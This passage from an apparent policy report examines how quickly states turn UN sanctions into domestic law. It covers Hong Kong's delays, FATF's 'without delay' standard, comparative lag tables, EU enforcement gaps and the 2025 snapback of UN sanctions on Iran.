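Yash Ghai, a constitutional scholar at the University of Hong Kong, advised them that section 3(5) was unconstitutional. The Basic Law, Hong Kong's constitution, gives the legislature the power to make laws, and he argued that the legislature could not give up final control over them. He also doubted that disclosing a covering note attached to a public resolution would harm anyone.

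The government replied that the Basic Law does not separate powers rigidly, and that legislators had no say over the British Orders either. It said that foreign affairs are Beijing's responsibility, so local legislators could not vote to repeal a regulation. Ng's group answered that the British Orders were British legislation, laid before the Parliament in London, while these regulations are Hong Kong law. Its members considered suing in their own names, since they found no precedent for a legislature challenging a statute in this way. They also proposed putting the standard enforcement rules in the Ordinance itself and listing only the changing targets in a schedule. Officials said that resolutions differed too much for this, but the legislators later found that most of the 26 regulations they studied used similar wording.

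The Ordinance originally covered only sanctions "against a place", but many regulations targeted people. An earlier group of legislators had concluded that a 2002 regulation aimed at Usama bin Laden, al-Qaida and the Taliban was void for that reason. Officials had said in 2001 that sanctions not directed at a place needed an amendment, but they later argued that a "place" included the people in it. The legislature extended the Ordinance to people in June 2018.

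### How long Hong Kong takes

The government's own dates don't support its main defence of section 3(5), which was speed. The Council's 2003 sanctions on Liberia ran for a year and expired on 21 December 2004. Hong Kong's regulation implementing them appeared 18 days earlier, on 3 December. Officials could fall back on export licensing for weapons and on immigration law for travel bans, but they had no equivalent for an asset freeze. In March 2004 the Council ordered states to freeze the assets of Charles Taylor, Liberia's former president, but Hong Kong could not do so until June 2005.

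The Hong Kong Legislative Council's *Report of the Subcommittee to Examine the Implementation in Hong Kong* (2020) lists 36 later regulations, with the date of each resolution and the month in which the instruction arrived. The quickest was made 78 days after the Security Council's vote. A regulation of 22 June 2018 implemented five North Korea resolutions together. The oldest dated from March 2016, and Beijing's instruction to implement it had arrived that month. Hong Kong implemented Resolution 2321, another of the five, 569 days after the vote, compared with 84 days in Switzerland.

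Annual renewals also left gaps in Hong Kong's sanctions. Its regulations on the Central African Republic expired on 31 January in 2018, 2019 and 2020, when the Council's own measures were due to end. The Council renewed its measures on time in each of those years, but Hong Kong's replacements came 128, 120 and 105 days later, leaving the city without these prohibitions for about a third of each year. Long delays still occur. On 21 November 2025, the Hong Kong Government (2025) renewed its sanctions on the country to give effect to a resolution adopted that summer.

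Hong Kong can add new names under an existing regulation much faster. Since June 2018 officials have been able to publish them on a government website instead of waiting for the Gazette, which usually appears on Fridays. The day after the UN committee listed Sami al-Jaburi, Hong Kong's Insurance Authority (2026) circulated an updated ISIL and al-Qaida list, presumably to add him.

Hong Kong still waits for the UN to release an updated list before updating its own. On 10 March, New York time, the UN's Taliban committee amended 22 entries. The next day, the Security Bureau's *Publication of list of individuals and entities under the United Nations Sanctions* (2026) told firms that the new version was not yet available and that the city would update its website once the list was released. The Insurance Authority circulated the updated list on 12 March.

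Outsiders can therefore find the exact date of almost every Hong Kong measure. The instructions behind the measures remain secret, except for the month each arrived, which legislators learned only by asking. By 2020, Hong Kong had never prosecuted anyone under these regulations, although police had investigated 201 suspected cases and customs 99 in the five years to 2018.

### Japan, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates

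Japan implements UN sanctions through its Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act. The Foreign Ministry names the targets in a notice in the official gazette. Payments to them then need a permit, which the government does not normally grant. The Act was designed for cross-border dealings, so a 2014 statute added controls on dealings inside Japan with terrorists on the UN list. Those controls take effect when the National Public Safety Commission, which oversees the police, publishes an announcement in the gazette.

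In South Korea, the Financial Services Commission issues a public notice restricting dealings with the parties it targets, under an act against financing terrorism and weapons of mass destruction. The notice appears to refer to the UN's lists. If so, a new name under a regime it already covers would not need a separate Korean decision. The trade ministry restricts goods through another public notice. Both notices are dated, but a name adopted by reference takes its date from the UN.

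The United Arab Emirates relies less on officials acting each time the UN lists someone. In 2020 its Cabinet ordered everyone in the country to freeze the assets of anyone on the UN list without delay, defined as within 24 hours of the listing. A government office for export controls and non-proliferation emails new names to registered firms. Because the 24 hours run from the listing, an outsider can work out the deadline from the UN's announcement alone.

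### Taiwan

Taiwan has had no seat at the UN since October 1971, when the General Assembly gave China's seat to the government in Beijing. UN sanctions committees do not notify it of listings, and Article 25 of the UN Charter does not bind it as a member. But its Counter-Terrorism Financing Act of 2016 requires the Ministry of Justice to designate people the Security Council has listed over terrorism or weapons of mass destruction, and to publish their names. The ministry cannot remove such a name until the UN does, though Taiwan's legislature could end this arrangement.

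Taiwan imposes trade bans separately, under its Foreign Trade Act. The government can prohibit trade with a country for national security reasons, but must send the ban to the legislature for confirmation within a month. In September 2017 Taiwan stopped all trade with North Korea, which went further than the Council had. Both the designations and the trade bans are public and dated.

### Fast when the government wants it

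China's ban on North Korean coal and seafood shows that implementing sanctions by government instruction can be quick. The ban took effect ten days after the resolution, and the two agencies that issued it did not need a parliamentary vote. Hong Kong's executive did not need one either, but it took 321 days to implement the same resolution. Drafting and approval in Beijing and Hong Kong can take far longer than a parliamentary debate.

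Without a vote, nobody has to defend a decision to do nothing. China rejected the return of UN sanctions on Iran in September 2025. It could keep them out of its domestic law without repealing anything or announcing an exception, because the names reach banks' lists only after a Foreign Ministry notice, and Hong Kong can make a regulation only when instructed. The Hong Kong Insurance Authority's notices from March to early October 2026 include no new regulation on Iran, though one could exist that the notices omit.

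In Hong Kong, outsiders cannot tell whether Beijing has withheld an instruction or is slow to send one. Some regulations have appeared more than a year after the resolution, so outsiders could wait that long before they had good reason to suspect that Beijing had never sent an instruction. By contrast, the United States let in Rhodesian chrome by a public vote in Congress.

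## How quickly and how completely states give effect to UN sanctions

The UN Charter sets no deadline for carrying out a Security Council decision. A resolution may set a date for a particular step, but otherwise there is no agreed point at which delay becomes a breach. FATF has set a standard for some asset freezes and sends assessors to check whether countries meet it. These assessments cover most of the world, but only for freezes aimed at terrorism and weapons of mass destruction. For trade bans, arms embargoes and freezes under sanctions regimes such as the one on Haiti, the best evidence of speed is the dates on the legal texts.

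### What "without delay" means

Under FATF's Recommendation 6 on terrorism, as reproduced in *Recommendation 6* by its Caribbean affiliate, CFATF, countries must freeze without delay the assets of anyone whom the Security Council has designated, or whom they have designated themselves under Resolution 1373. They must also ensure that nobody provides those people with funds. Recommendation 7 requires the same for people the UN has listed over weapons of mass destruction, which in practice means the programmes of North Korea and Iran.

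Thomson Reuters' *Without delay*, an entry in a financial rulebook, defines the term as "ideally, within a matter of hours" of the decision by the Council or its committee, to stop the money from leaving. Under Resolution 1373, the period begins only when a country has reasonable grounds to suspect that someone is a terrorist or finances terrorism. Because the government itself decides when it has those grounds, it can hardly be late.

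FATF assesses each country on technical compliance, meaning whether it has the necessary laws and powers, and on effectiveness. For effectiveness, assessors rate the country high, substantial, moderate or low on eleven outcomes, including whether it stops terrorists and weapons programmes from moving money.

The legal test is demanding. FATF's *5th Round Revised Methodology*, the assessors' manual for the round of evaluations that began in 2024, requires a country to:

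- oblige every person and company, not only banks, to freeze a listed person's assets without delay and without warning;
- extend the freeze to property the person owns jointly or controls indirectly, and to the assets of anyone acting on the person's behalf;
- pass new names immediately to banks and to businesses such as estate agents and lawyers;
- make those firms report what they have frozen and any transaction the customer attempted;
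- protect third parties who act in good faith.

For weapons-related sanctions, the country must also monitor firms and be able to punish them. The EU's planned record-keeping duty for UN-listed customers would not meet the first requirement.

### Laws on paper and laws in use

FATF (2022) reviewed the evaluations that it and its nine regional affiliates had published since 2013, which covered 120 of 205 jurisdictions by the end of 2021. It found that 76 per cent of countries had satisfactorily put FATF's 40 Recommendations into law, up from 36 per cent in 2012.

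The results on speed were much worse. FATF's staff read 59 of the evaluations closely, 29 of them on FATF members and 30 on countries that belonged only to a regional affiliate. Only about twenty of these countries (34 per cent) gave legal effect without delay to UN listings over weapons of mass destruction. Others were late or had no legal means to do so. Across all the evaluations, assessors rated 52 per cent of FATF members and 82 per cent of the other countries low or moderate at keeping money from weapons programmes.

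FATF also found that only 40 per cent of jurisdictions had used sanctions to freeze terrorist assets. That figure is harder to interpret, because a country where no listed person keeps money has nothing to freeze. Romania, for example, had found no funds belonging to people the UN had listed over weapons programmes when evaluators examined it in 2023. According to MONEYVAL, Romania had frozen assets under the EU's own sanctions on Syria, so its authorities evidently knew how. The 34 per cent figure is better evidence of weakness, because it measures how quickly a listing becomes law, whether or not there are funds to freeze.

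The evaluations behind these findings spanned almost nine years, and some described systems that governments have since replaced. Britain, for instance, relied on EU regulations for most UN asset freezes until the end of 2020.

FATF (2025) reported in June that only 16 per cent of assessed countries had shown high or substantial effectiveness in applying UN financial sanctions over weapons of mass destruction. The 2022 percentages imply that the share was 48 per cent among FATF members and 18 per cent among other countries. The 2025 overall figure is below both, which suggests that the countries evaluated later did worse on the whole, not that any particular country declined.

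Slow listing only partly explains such a low score. A country can freeze every listed account within an hour and still let North Korea move money through people and companies that nobody has listed. The 2025 report describes intermediaries, hidden ownership, virtual assets and shipping as the main ways around the sanctions. It also attributes to North Korea the February 2025 theft of $1.5 billion from ByBit, a cryptocurrency exchange, which faster adoption of UN names would not have stopped.

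The new round of evaluations has produced too few reports to replace the global figure. FATF published the first two in December 2025. It adopted reports on Austria, Italy and Singapore in February 2026 and on Canada and Türkiye in June. The Canada and Türkiye reports are due for publication in September or October (FATF, 2026). FATF's *Consolidated assessment ratings* now has a separate table for the round. Comparing Singapore with Austria and Italy should be useful, because Austria and Italy depend on the EU for most UN freezes, while Singapore's regulations define their targets by the UN's own designations.

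Countries also face more pressure to act on the results. Each now receives a short list of key actions and has three years to carry them out. If it fails, FATF can send a high-level mission and issue a public statement.

Slow asset freezes can also contribute to a country's placement on FATF's "grey list" of countries under closer monitoring. Angola made a political commitment to reform in October 2024. A year later, it still had to show that it could apply financial sanctions without delay, according to *GreyBlack List* (2025), the Albanian FIU's copy of FATF's announcement. The Security Council has no comparable measure for governments that are late in imposing a trade ban.

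### Measured lags

The table gives the implementation lag for cases with a public record, in calendar days where both dates are known. The cases are not a random sample, because they over-represent governments that publish their legal texts and include some of Hong Kong's worst delays.

| Type of measure | UN decision | Domestic effect | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| New name on an existing list | Sami al-Jaburi, 26 March 2026 | Britain and Switzerland: from the committee's decision | none |
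| New name on an existing list | Sami al-Jaburi, 26 March 2026 | Sweden: interim freeze, 27 March 2026 | 1 day |
| New name on an existing list | Sami al-Jaburi, 26 March 2026 | EU: regulation adopted 1 April 2026 | 6 days |
| New regime | Haiti, Resolution 2653, 21 October 2022 | Britain: 28 December 2022 | 68 days |
| New freeze under an existing regime | Charles Taylor, March 2004 | Hong Kong: June 2005 | about 15 months |
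| Arms embargo | Rwanda, Resolution 918, May 1994 | United States: May 1994 | 9 days |
| Ban on rough diamonds | Sierra Leone, July 2000 | United States: January 2001 | about 6 months |
| Trade and other sectoral bans | North Korea, Resolution 2270, 2 March 2016 | Switzerland: 18 May 2016 | 77 days |
| Trade and other sectoral bans | North Korea, Resolution 2270, 2 March 2016 | Hong Kong: 22 June 2018 | 842 days |
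| Trade and other sectoral bans | North Korea, Resolution 2321, 30 November 2016 | Switzerland: 22 February 2017 | 84 days |
| Trade and other sectoral bans | North Korea, Resolution 2321, 30 November 2016 | Hong Kong: 22 June 2018 | 569 days |
| Import bans | North Korea, Resolution 2371, 5 August 2017 | Mainland China: 15 August 2017 | 10 days |
| Import bans | North Korea, Resolution 2371, 5 August 2017 | Hong Kong: 22 June 2018 | 321 days |
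| Relief from sanctions | Iran, Resolution 2231, 20 July 2015 | EU: first provisions, 31 July 2015 | 11 days |
| Exemption for aid | Resolution 2664, 9 December 2022 | United States: 20 December 2022 | 11 days |
| Exemption for aid | Resolution 2664, 9 December 2022 | Britain: 9 February 2023 | 62 days |
| Exemption for aid | Resolution 2664, 9 December 2022 | EU: regulation adopted 14 February 2023 | 67 days |

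How quickly a state applies UN sanctions depends as much on the type of measure as on the country. In Switzerland, for example, the automatic clause took effect two days after the Council adopted Resolution 2270. Swiss banks therefore had to act on any names in the resolution almost at once, while the restrictions on goods, shipping and education did not take effect until 18 May.

In those 77 days, Swiss officials had to revise the whole North Korea ordinance, Mondaq reported. They added luxury watches, snowmobiles, lead crystal, sports equipment and certain aviation fuels to the banned exports, and prohibited purchases of coal, iron, gold and some ores. Every other export to North Korea now needed advance permission from SECO. North Korean citizens could no longer take courses in subjects such as nuclear engineering. Swiss banks had until 2 June to close any branches and accounts in North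 Korea, so the last step came 92 days after the resolution.

Resolution 2321 took about as long to implement, although officials only had to amend the new ordinance. Banks again got extra time and had 121 days from the Council's vote to close North Korean diplomats' surplus accounts.

A count of new rules can understate how much of a resolution a country has implemented. The Permanent Mission of Switzerland to the UN reported to the sanctions committee that several paragraphs of Resolution 2321 needed no new provisions. Switzerland had no North Korean ships on its register to remove, and existing law let it expel people working for North Korean banks. Governments write these reports themselves, so they are better evidence of what the law provides than of how officials enforce it.

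The harm from a delay also depends on the measure. Six days is enough time to empty a bank account, so a freeze that starts later may freeze nothing. A coal ban that starts two months late loses two months of pressure but still stops later shipments. This difference is a good reason for FATF to demand that freezes take effect within hours, but it does not excuse Hong Kong's 842-day delay.

Some EU countries have argued that Europe's delay matters less than it appears to. Lithuania told its evaluators that the EU's own lists in this field included many people the UN had not listed, and that Lithuanian firms acted on UN names without waiting for Brussels. Most of the firms the evaluators met confirmed this. Evaluators of Poland noted that the EU had already listed the Iranian targets by the time the UN designated them. Both arguments are reasonable for North Korea and Iran, where the EU had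 extensive sanctions of its own. Neither applies to al-Jaburi, because no EU-wide rule froze his money until the Commission acted.

### Relief arrives late too

On 9 December 2022 the Security Council adopted Resolution 2664, which created a general exemption for humanitarian aid from the UN's asset freezes. It allowed the UN, its partners and other aid organisations to make the payments and supply the goods that relief work needed, even if a listed person controlled the area or the local bank. But the exemption did not protect a bank from national law until the government had implemented it.

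The United States implemented the humanitarian exemption in Resolution 2664, adopted on 9 December 2022, before Britain and the EU did. OFAC issued general licences on 20 December, which did not need the President's signature. Britain's Sanctions (Humanitarian Exception) (Amendment) Regulations 2023 came into force on 9 February, and the EU Council adopted Regulation 2023/331 on 14 February. The EU regulation covered regimes that carried over the UN's lists, but several regimes that combined UN and EU names were not covered until another regulation on 31 March, 112 days after the resolution.

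In Britain, a new name on the UN's al-Qaida list applied immediately, but the Security Council's exemption for aid took 62 days to take effect. Until then, an aid payment that the Council had allowed could still be a crime unless an existing exception or licence covered it. Switzerland's automatic clause does not cover exemptions, so the Federal Council had to write this one into its own ordinances.

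A drafter could avoid this problem by making the domestic freeze subject to the current version of any exemption the Council adopts. This would also have kept the law up to date when the exemption changed. The exemption in Resolution 2664 originally applied to the ISIL and al-Qaida list for only two years, and Resolution 2761 removed that limit in December 2024. Any state that had copied the original expiry date into its law had to amend it again. In June 2026, FATF was still reminding governments to take Resolution 2761 into account.

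FATF's assessments give governments less reason to hurry when unfreezing assets than when freezing them. Its manual requires countries to freeze assets without delay. For people who have been delisted, it calls for publicly known procedures and immediate notice to banks once the authorities have unfrozen the assets, but it sets no time limit for the unfreezing itself. A country's rating can therefore fall if it freezes assets late, whereas delays in unfreezing them mostly hurt the account holder.

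Governments can lift sanctions on time if they know the date in advance. On 18 October 2015, after Resolution 2231 had endorsed that year's nuclear agreement with Iran, the EU Council adopted a regulation lifting many of its Iran sanctions. The regulation applied from 16 January 2016, 90 days later, when the agreement's main sanctions relief began. The same governments had to reimpose sanctions when UN sanctions on Iran later returned.

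### Getting the names to the banks

Once a freeze is law, banks still need the new names in a form their software can read. In the EU, the Council publishes new targets as a legal text in the Official Journal, and a department of the European Commission then enters them in a database that screening programs can use.

According to OpenSanctions' *EU sanctions data*, the EU's sanctions database usually lags behind the legal texts by a day or two. The delay can reach a week after a large sanctions package, and at least once it reached three weeks over Christmas. During that time, a bank that relies on the database can make a forbidden payment without any alert. OpenSanctions supplies sanctions data itself, so it has a commercial interest in the problem, but anyone can compare the dates of the legal texts with those of the database. When OpenSanctions asked the EU to explain the delays, the Council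 referred it to the Commission. The Commission replied that its only document on the subject was a software manual, which it would not release for security reasons.

EU law now allows less delay. A 2024 regulation on instant payments requires payment firms to check their customers "immediately" after new sanctions. Larger firms can pay staff or a data supplier to transcribe the Official Journal, but every firm has to solve the same problem separately.

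MONEYVAL notes that the European Commission's database includes UN sanctions that the EU has not yet implemented, and that the database marks these as pending.

Banks are also much better prepared than other businesses. In more than two-thirds of the 59 countries FATF sampled in 2022, financial institutions had at least a medium understanding of their duties under weapons-related sanctions. Among businesses such as law firms and estate agents, understanding was poor or unclear in 70 per cent of countries. A listed person who cannot move money through a bank may therefore still be able to sell a flat.

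### Penalties that did not arrive on time

EU member states have been late with penalties. Directive 2024/1226, which came into force on 19 May 2024, requires them to criminalise specified breaches of EU sanctions, including UN sanctions that the EU has adopted. It also sets minimum standards for penalties and for how long prosecutors have to bring a case. States need not criminalise some breaches involving less than €10,000.

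EU member states had until 20 May 2025 to put the EU sanctions criminalisation directive into national law. In July 2025, the Commission sent formal warnings to 18 of the 27 for failing to do so fully. According to *EU member state transposition of the EU sanctions criminalisation directive* (O'Kane, 2026), by 18 June 2026 the Commission had closed six of the cases and was continuing nine, which leaves three unaccounted for. The closed cases included Germany, Portugal and Romania. Italy, Czechia, Hungary and Malta had passed laws since the warnings, but their cases were still open.

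People in the countries that received a warning could still be punished for breaking sanctions, because EU sanctions regulations already require each member state to have effective penalties. The EU wanted common standards because these penalties varied between countries, and they still varied a year after the deadline.

### Thin inspection

Supervision is weaker than legislation almost everywhere. Only 10 per cent of the countries in FATF's 2022 review had an effective system for supervising banks and other firms. That rating covers money laundering as well as sanctions, so it does not show how often sanctions breaches go unnoticed.

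GPK-S's *Nachkontrolle* (2023) ("follow-up inspection") is a report by the Swiss upper house's oversight committee, which had been examining sanctions enforcement since 2016. An earlier evaluation for parliament had found that businesses mostly complied, but that border checks and SECO's inspections were deficient. By 2023, the government had improved its data and targeted its checks more precisely, but the number of breaches it detected had not really risen.

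The checks were modest. In 2021, SECO wrote to everyone who had imported Russian-made firearms from the EU and asked for proof that the guns had entered the EU legally. It also had Swiss airspace monitored after a UN panel asked questions about the arms embargo on Libya. Neither check found a breach. The customs office mostly met its targets for catching violations, but those targets also counted breaches of ordinary weapons law, and people were ordering many illegal weapons online.

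The new Swiss customs system is meant to catch mistakes such as entering North Korea's country code instead of South Korea's. It can't detect deliberate lies, and the government accepted that only physical checks could. Customs officers in Rotterdam found the vodka apparently bound for North Korea because of a tip-off.

Rules that flag shipments by product code can catch exporters who declare their goods. In Lithuania, one such rule flagged shipments to Belarus of hydrofluoric acid, which has both civilian and military uses. The exporter had no licence, and a court fined the firm €800 in 2016.

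The Swiss government saw little use in unannounced visits to firms. It argued that in ordinary export control, officials know which companies hold licences and can visit them, whereas sanctions apply to everyone in the country. This is a fair objection to random visits but a weak one when officials already suspect a firm, and the committee asked the government not to rule out visits in those cases.

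Switzerland's sanctions system had little spare capacity when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. The government quickly adopted the EU's sanctions, which SECO enforces along with the UN's, and SECO then had so much work that it could not increase its inspections at first. Several cantons did not initially understand that they had a part to play, although their tax offices and land registries may know what a sanctioned person owns.

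More checks without more detected breaches could mean that Swiss firms obey the rules, as the earlier evaluation found, or that the checks are poorly targeted. The government and parliament cannot tell which without physical inspections chosen independently of what firms declare.

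## The return of UN sanctions on Iran in September 2025

The Security Council imposed sanctions on Iran over its nuclear programme between 2006 and 2010. In July 2015 Iran accepted limits on the programme in a deal with China, France, Germany, Russia, Britain, the United States and the EU. In return, Resolution 2231 provided for the UN sanctions to end, and they ended in January 2016. The resolution also contained a snapback clause that could restore them. France, Germany and Britain (the E3) used it in August 2025, and the sanctions returned 30 days later without a new Council decision. This is the closest real test of an international measure that stays inactive until governments declare it, as an AI halt might.

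### A vote on keeping the sanctions lifted

A permanent member can normally stop UN sanctions by vetoing the resolution that would impose them. To prevent Russia or China from blocking the return of sanctions on Iran this way, Resolution 2231 required the Council to vote on keeping the sanctions lifted, not on restoring them.

Security Council Report (2025) describes a two-stage process. A party that believed another was in "significant non-performance" could take the matter to the deal's joint commission, whose dispute procedure allowed up to 35 days to settle it. If that failed, the party could notify the Security Council, which started a 30-day period. If no member proposed a resolution within ten days to continue the sanctions relief, the Council's president had to propose one and put it to a vote.

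Unless the Council adopted that resolution, the old sanctions would apply again from midnight Greenwich time after the thirtieth day. They would therefore return if the vote failed or if no vote took place. Any permanent member that wanted the sanctions back could veto the resolution, and the permanent members that opposed them could not use a veto to stop their return.

One government could start the process alone, and could stop it by telling the Council within the 30 days that it had settled the issue. The EU had no such right, because the resolution gives it only to participating states. The notifying state did not have to prove a breach. The Procedure of the UN Security Council's *Five members belonging to the Non-Aligned Movement* quotes paragraph 11 of the resolution, which refers to an issue that the state "believes constitutes significant non-performance".

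The same paragraph contains the words "acting under Article 41", so the Council had already taken the binding decision in 2015. Ten years later, that decision could serve as the basis for applying laws that require one, such as section 5 of the American Act.

If no government used the snapback clause, it would expire with Resolution 2231 on 18 October 2025, and the Security Council would end its consideration of Iran's nuclear programme. Since the process took 30 days, a government that wanted the sanctions back had to notify the Council by mid-September.

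The United States had tried to restore the sanctions in 2020, two years after leaving the nuclear deal. It argued that it was still a participant under Resolution 2231, but most of the Council disagreed and the UN Secretariat did not reimpose them.

### Thirty days in 2025

The three European governments first offered to extend the deal temporarily if Iran let international inspectors back into its nuclear sites, accounted for its highly enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States, according to Security Council Report's *Vote on a Draft Resolution to Delay the “Snapback” of UN Sanctions* (2025). Iran did not take up the offer, and the three governments notified the Council on 28 August.

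In their letter, the E3 (2025) said they were "each acting individually in our national capacity". One valid notification was enough, so a flaw in one government's position would not have invalidated the other two notifications. The E3 traced Iran's breaches to an inspectors' report of November 2019. By August 2025, they said, Iran had over 40 times as much enriched uranium as the deal allowed. Several hundred kilograms of it, enriched to up to 60 per cent (weapons normally use about 90 per cent), had been unaccounted for since American and Israeli strikes on Iranian nuclear sites that June.

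On 8 September South Korea, which held the Council's presidency, introduced the resolution that the clause required but did not immediately call a vote because talks were continuing. The next day, Iran and the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, agreed on a way to resume cooperation. The agreement set no deadlines for Iran and did not satisfy the three governments.

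On 19 September, the Security Council voted on a resolution to continue sanctions relief for Iran. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief* records four votes in favour, from Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia, nine against and two abstentions. South Korea, which had introduced the text, abstained. The resolution needed nine votes in favour, and even with nine, the votes against from Britain, France and the United States would have vetoed it.

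Russia and China then proposed extending Resolution 2231 by six months, to 18 April 2026. The proposal failed on 26 September, when all fifteen members voted as they had a week earlier, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. The Russian representative told the Council afterwards, "There has been no snapback and there will be no snapback."

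The 30 days ended at 8 p.m. in New York on 27 September (midnight GMT). According to a UN notice reproduced by Iran Watch (2025), all the provisions of six resolutions adopted between 2006 and 2010 applied again as they had before July 2015. The UN had also re-established the Iran sanctions list, with 43 individuals and 78 entities. It had taken down its previous Iran list after October 2023, when the remaining restrictions under Resolution 2231 expired.

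### What governments did next

The restored resolutions require states to freeze the assets of listed people and entities, and they restrict arms sales and help for Iran's missile programme. They also order Iran to suspend uranium enrichment, which other countries cannot compel through their own laws.

The EU Council adopted its regulations on 29 September, one day after the UN sanctions returned. The regulations went well beyond the UN's measures, which include no oil embargo. They also restored the EU's own earlier sanctions, including a ban on importing Iranian oil and gas and a freeze on the Iranian central bank's assets.

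Britain listed 71 people and organisations the same day. These appear to be Britain's own listings, because a UK government press release gives a figure of 121 designations under the UN sanctions, which matches the number of names on the restored UN list. Regulations amending the British rules on Iran's nuclear programme came into force on 1 October.

Japan had frozen the assets of the same 43 people and 78 entities by 29 September. On 1 October, Turkey published a presidential decree freezing assets. New Zealand's new regulations came into force on 18 October. Switzerland's automatic clause could restore the names on the sanctions list but not the bans on goods.

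The return of UN sanctions made little difference to American law, because the United States had already restored its own, much broader sanctions in 2018. On 1 October the Treasury sanctioned more people and companies and presented this as support for the UN measures, but it used powers that did not depend on them.

### Why it took days

The United Kingdom took 68 days to implement the Haiti sanctions in 2022 but three or four days to implement the Iran sanctions in 2025, mainly because much of the work was already done.

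When the EU lifted sanctions, it amended its main Iran regulation of 2012 to delete many of the prohibitions, rather than repealing it. In 2025 its lawyers could largely put the old wording back. They did not have to work out again what counted as missile technology or which authority should license exceptions, as they would have for a new regime. New Zealand took three weeks, which is closer to what a government can expect when it has to make new regulations, even with an old set to copy.

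The names also already existed, so nobody had to argue about whom to list. From 28 August, officials knew the exact minute at which the sanctions would return unless the Council or the notifying states stopped the process, so they could spend September drafting instead of waiting for a decision.

Laws prepared in advance therefore took effect within days, at least where governments wanted them to. Britain and the EU were the quickest to restore broad sanctions, and three European governments had chosen the date. The United States supported the sanctions' return. The case does not show how quickly a government that disliked the sanctions but accepted them as binding would have acted.

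Preparing the law in advance also meant restoring an old list. The British press release names General Qasem Soleimani, whom an American drone had killed in January 2020. The restored list also could not include any company that had begun supplying Iran's nuclear programme since 2015. To sanction those companies, governments needed either a new decision from the sanctions committee or their own listings, and in practice they relied on their own.

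### Existing contracts and frozen money

Resolution 2231 has no wind-down period. The sanctions do not apply retroactively to contracts signed with Iran before their return, provided that carrying out those contracts is consistent with the deal and with the old resolutions. Requiring consistency with the old resolutions removes most of the protection, because a firm that had agreed to sell something they prohibited could not complete the sale.

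Any more generous terms required a government decision. The EU let firms carry out certain existing contracts, mainly for oil, gas and petrochemicals, until 1 January 2026. This did not weaken the UN sanctions, because the EU itself had imposed the oil and gas bans.

Resolution 1737, which first froze Iranian assets, allows three main exceptions, and national authorities have to deal with the sanctions committee before granting any of them:

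- For basic expenses such as food and rent, they notify the committee and can release the money if it does not object within five working days.
- For extraordinary expenses, the committee has to approve the release.
- For payments due under a contract that predates the listing, they notify the committee ten working days in advance.

Frozen funds can be released for rent if the sanctions committee does not object, but releasing them for extraordinary expenses requires its approval. The committee has been unable to take decisions since the sanctions returned, so requests for extraordinary expenses have to wait.

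### Did the sanctions return?

Russia, China and Iran say that UN sanctions on Iran did not return. In a letter of 2 September 2025, which Security Council Report summarises, they called the notification that France, Germany and Britain had sent to the Council "null and void". They argued that the three European countries had sided with the United States after it left the 2015 nuclear deal, had kept some national sanctions they should have lifted, and had not exhausted the available remedies before notifying the Council. Iran's UN mission also accused the European countries of bypassing the deal's dispute procedure.

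The first two of these complaints rest on a principle from the International Court of Justice's Namibia opinion, which held that a party that does not fulfil its own obligations cannot keep the rights it claims from the same relationship. Britain and the EU did retain sanctions that the deal had scheduled for removal in October 2023, but they justified this by citing Iran's earlier breaches, so the principle could count against Iran as well. The resolution itself requires only that the notifying state be a participant in the deal. The United States could not easily meet that requirement in 2020 because it had announced that it was ending its participation, whereas the three European states had never left.

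On 19 September, Britain's representative answered the objection about procedure by saying that Resolution 2231 requires only a notification from a participant. The resolution's wording supports her. The dispute procedure is in the deal, and a government that skipped it could breach the deal and still make a valid notification to the Council. The three governments also maintain that they followed the procedure, which they invoked in January 2020.

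Russia and China also argue that Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025, ending the sanctions permanently. But under the resolution's terms, the old sanctions would end on that date only if snapback had not already restored them. Their argument therefore works only if the snapback notification was invalid.

Iran made a different complaint about the UN's staff. Its ambassador wrote in the Iranian mission's *Letter dated 28 September 2025* (2025) that Resolution 2231 gave the Secretariat no mandate to announce the return of sanctions, and that the Secretariat had stayed out of a similar dispute in 2020. He accused it of taking sides, in breach of the Charter's rule that UN staff must not take instructions from governments.

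The Secretariat's note had large practical consequences because banks and ministries use the list on the UN website, and laws that refer to the current UN list follow whatever the UN treats as the list. In countries with such laws, UN staff in effect settled a question on which the Council's permanent members disagreed. The Secretariat had better grounds to act than in 2020, however, because this time the Council's president had put the required resolution to a vote and it had failed.

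Iran also cites the two votes in September as evidence that the Council had no consensus on the notification. The clause did not require consensus, because it was meant to let the sanctions return over some members' objections. France, by contrast, argued in 2026 that the Council's clear vote to reject the relief had put the six resolutions back into effect, according to a United Nations transcript.

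In a later letter, the E3 (2025) said that they had followed the procedure "to the letter" and that denying the return of sanctions was contrary to Article 25 of the UN Charter. Their argument is stronger on the text of the resolution. But the Charter does not appoint a judge for such disputes, and each government acts on its own reading.

### A committee that cannot work

The snapback clause restored the rules, the sanctions committee and its panel of experts without a new vote. Operating this system requires further decisions, most of which Russia and China can block.

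The committee takes decisions by consensus. Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) says that in April 2026 China and Russia apparently opposed an American request to update entries on the list and rejected the Secretariat's candidates for the panel of experts. The two countries maintain that neither the committee nor the panel exists. According to The Citizen's *UN faces contentious Iran nuclear vote ahead of General Assembly*, they said in March that the Council "cannot proceed to re-establish the 1737 Committee or its Panel of Experts".

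The Council decides procedural questions by nine votes, with no veto, so the majority could at least discuss the committee. In March the United States, as Council president, scheduled a briefing on the committee's work. China and Russia refused to approve the month's programme and objected to the draft report. On 12 March they voted against the agenda but lost by 11 votes to two, with two abstentions.

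The panel's mandate was due to end on 26 September 2026, and extending it required a resolution, which Russia and China could veto. The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran sanctions* (2026) reports that they vetoed an American draft on 17 September that would have extended the mandate for a year and that eleven Council members supported. The panel had never started work, because the committee had not approved any of its members. Britain's ambassador said the sanctions themselves remained "fully in force". The veto did not affect them, since the old resolutions have no expiry date.

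The dispute spread to the Council's other work. Members must agree each year on who chairs the sanctions committees and other subsidiary bodies, and by mid-September 2026 they had still not agreed on that year's chairs. In The National's *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock* (2026), Daniel Forti of the International Crisis Group, a conflict-research organisation, described this as Russian retaliation, with implicit Chinese support, for the return of the sanctions. Some committee work continued, and the al-Qaida committee was still adding names to its sanctions list in March.

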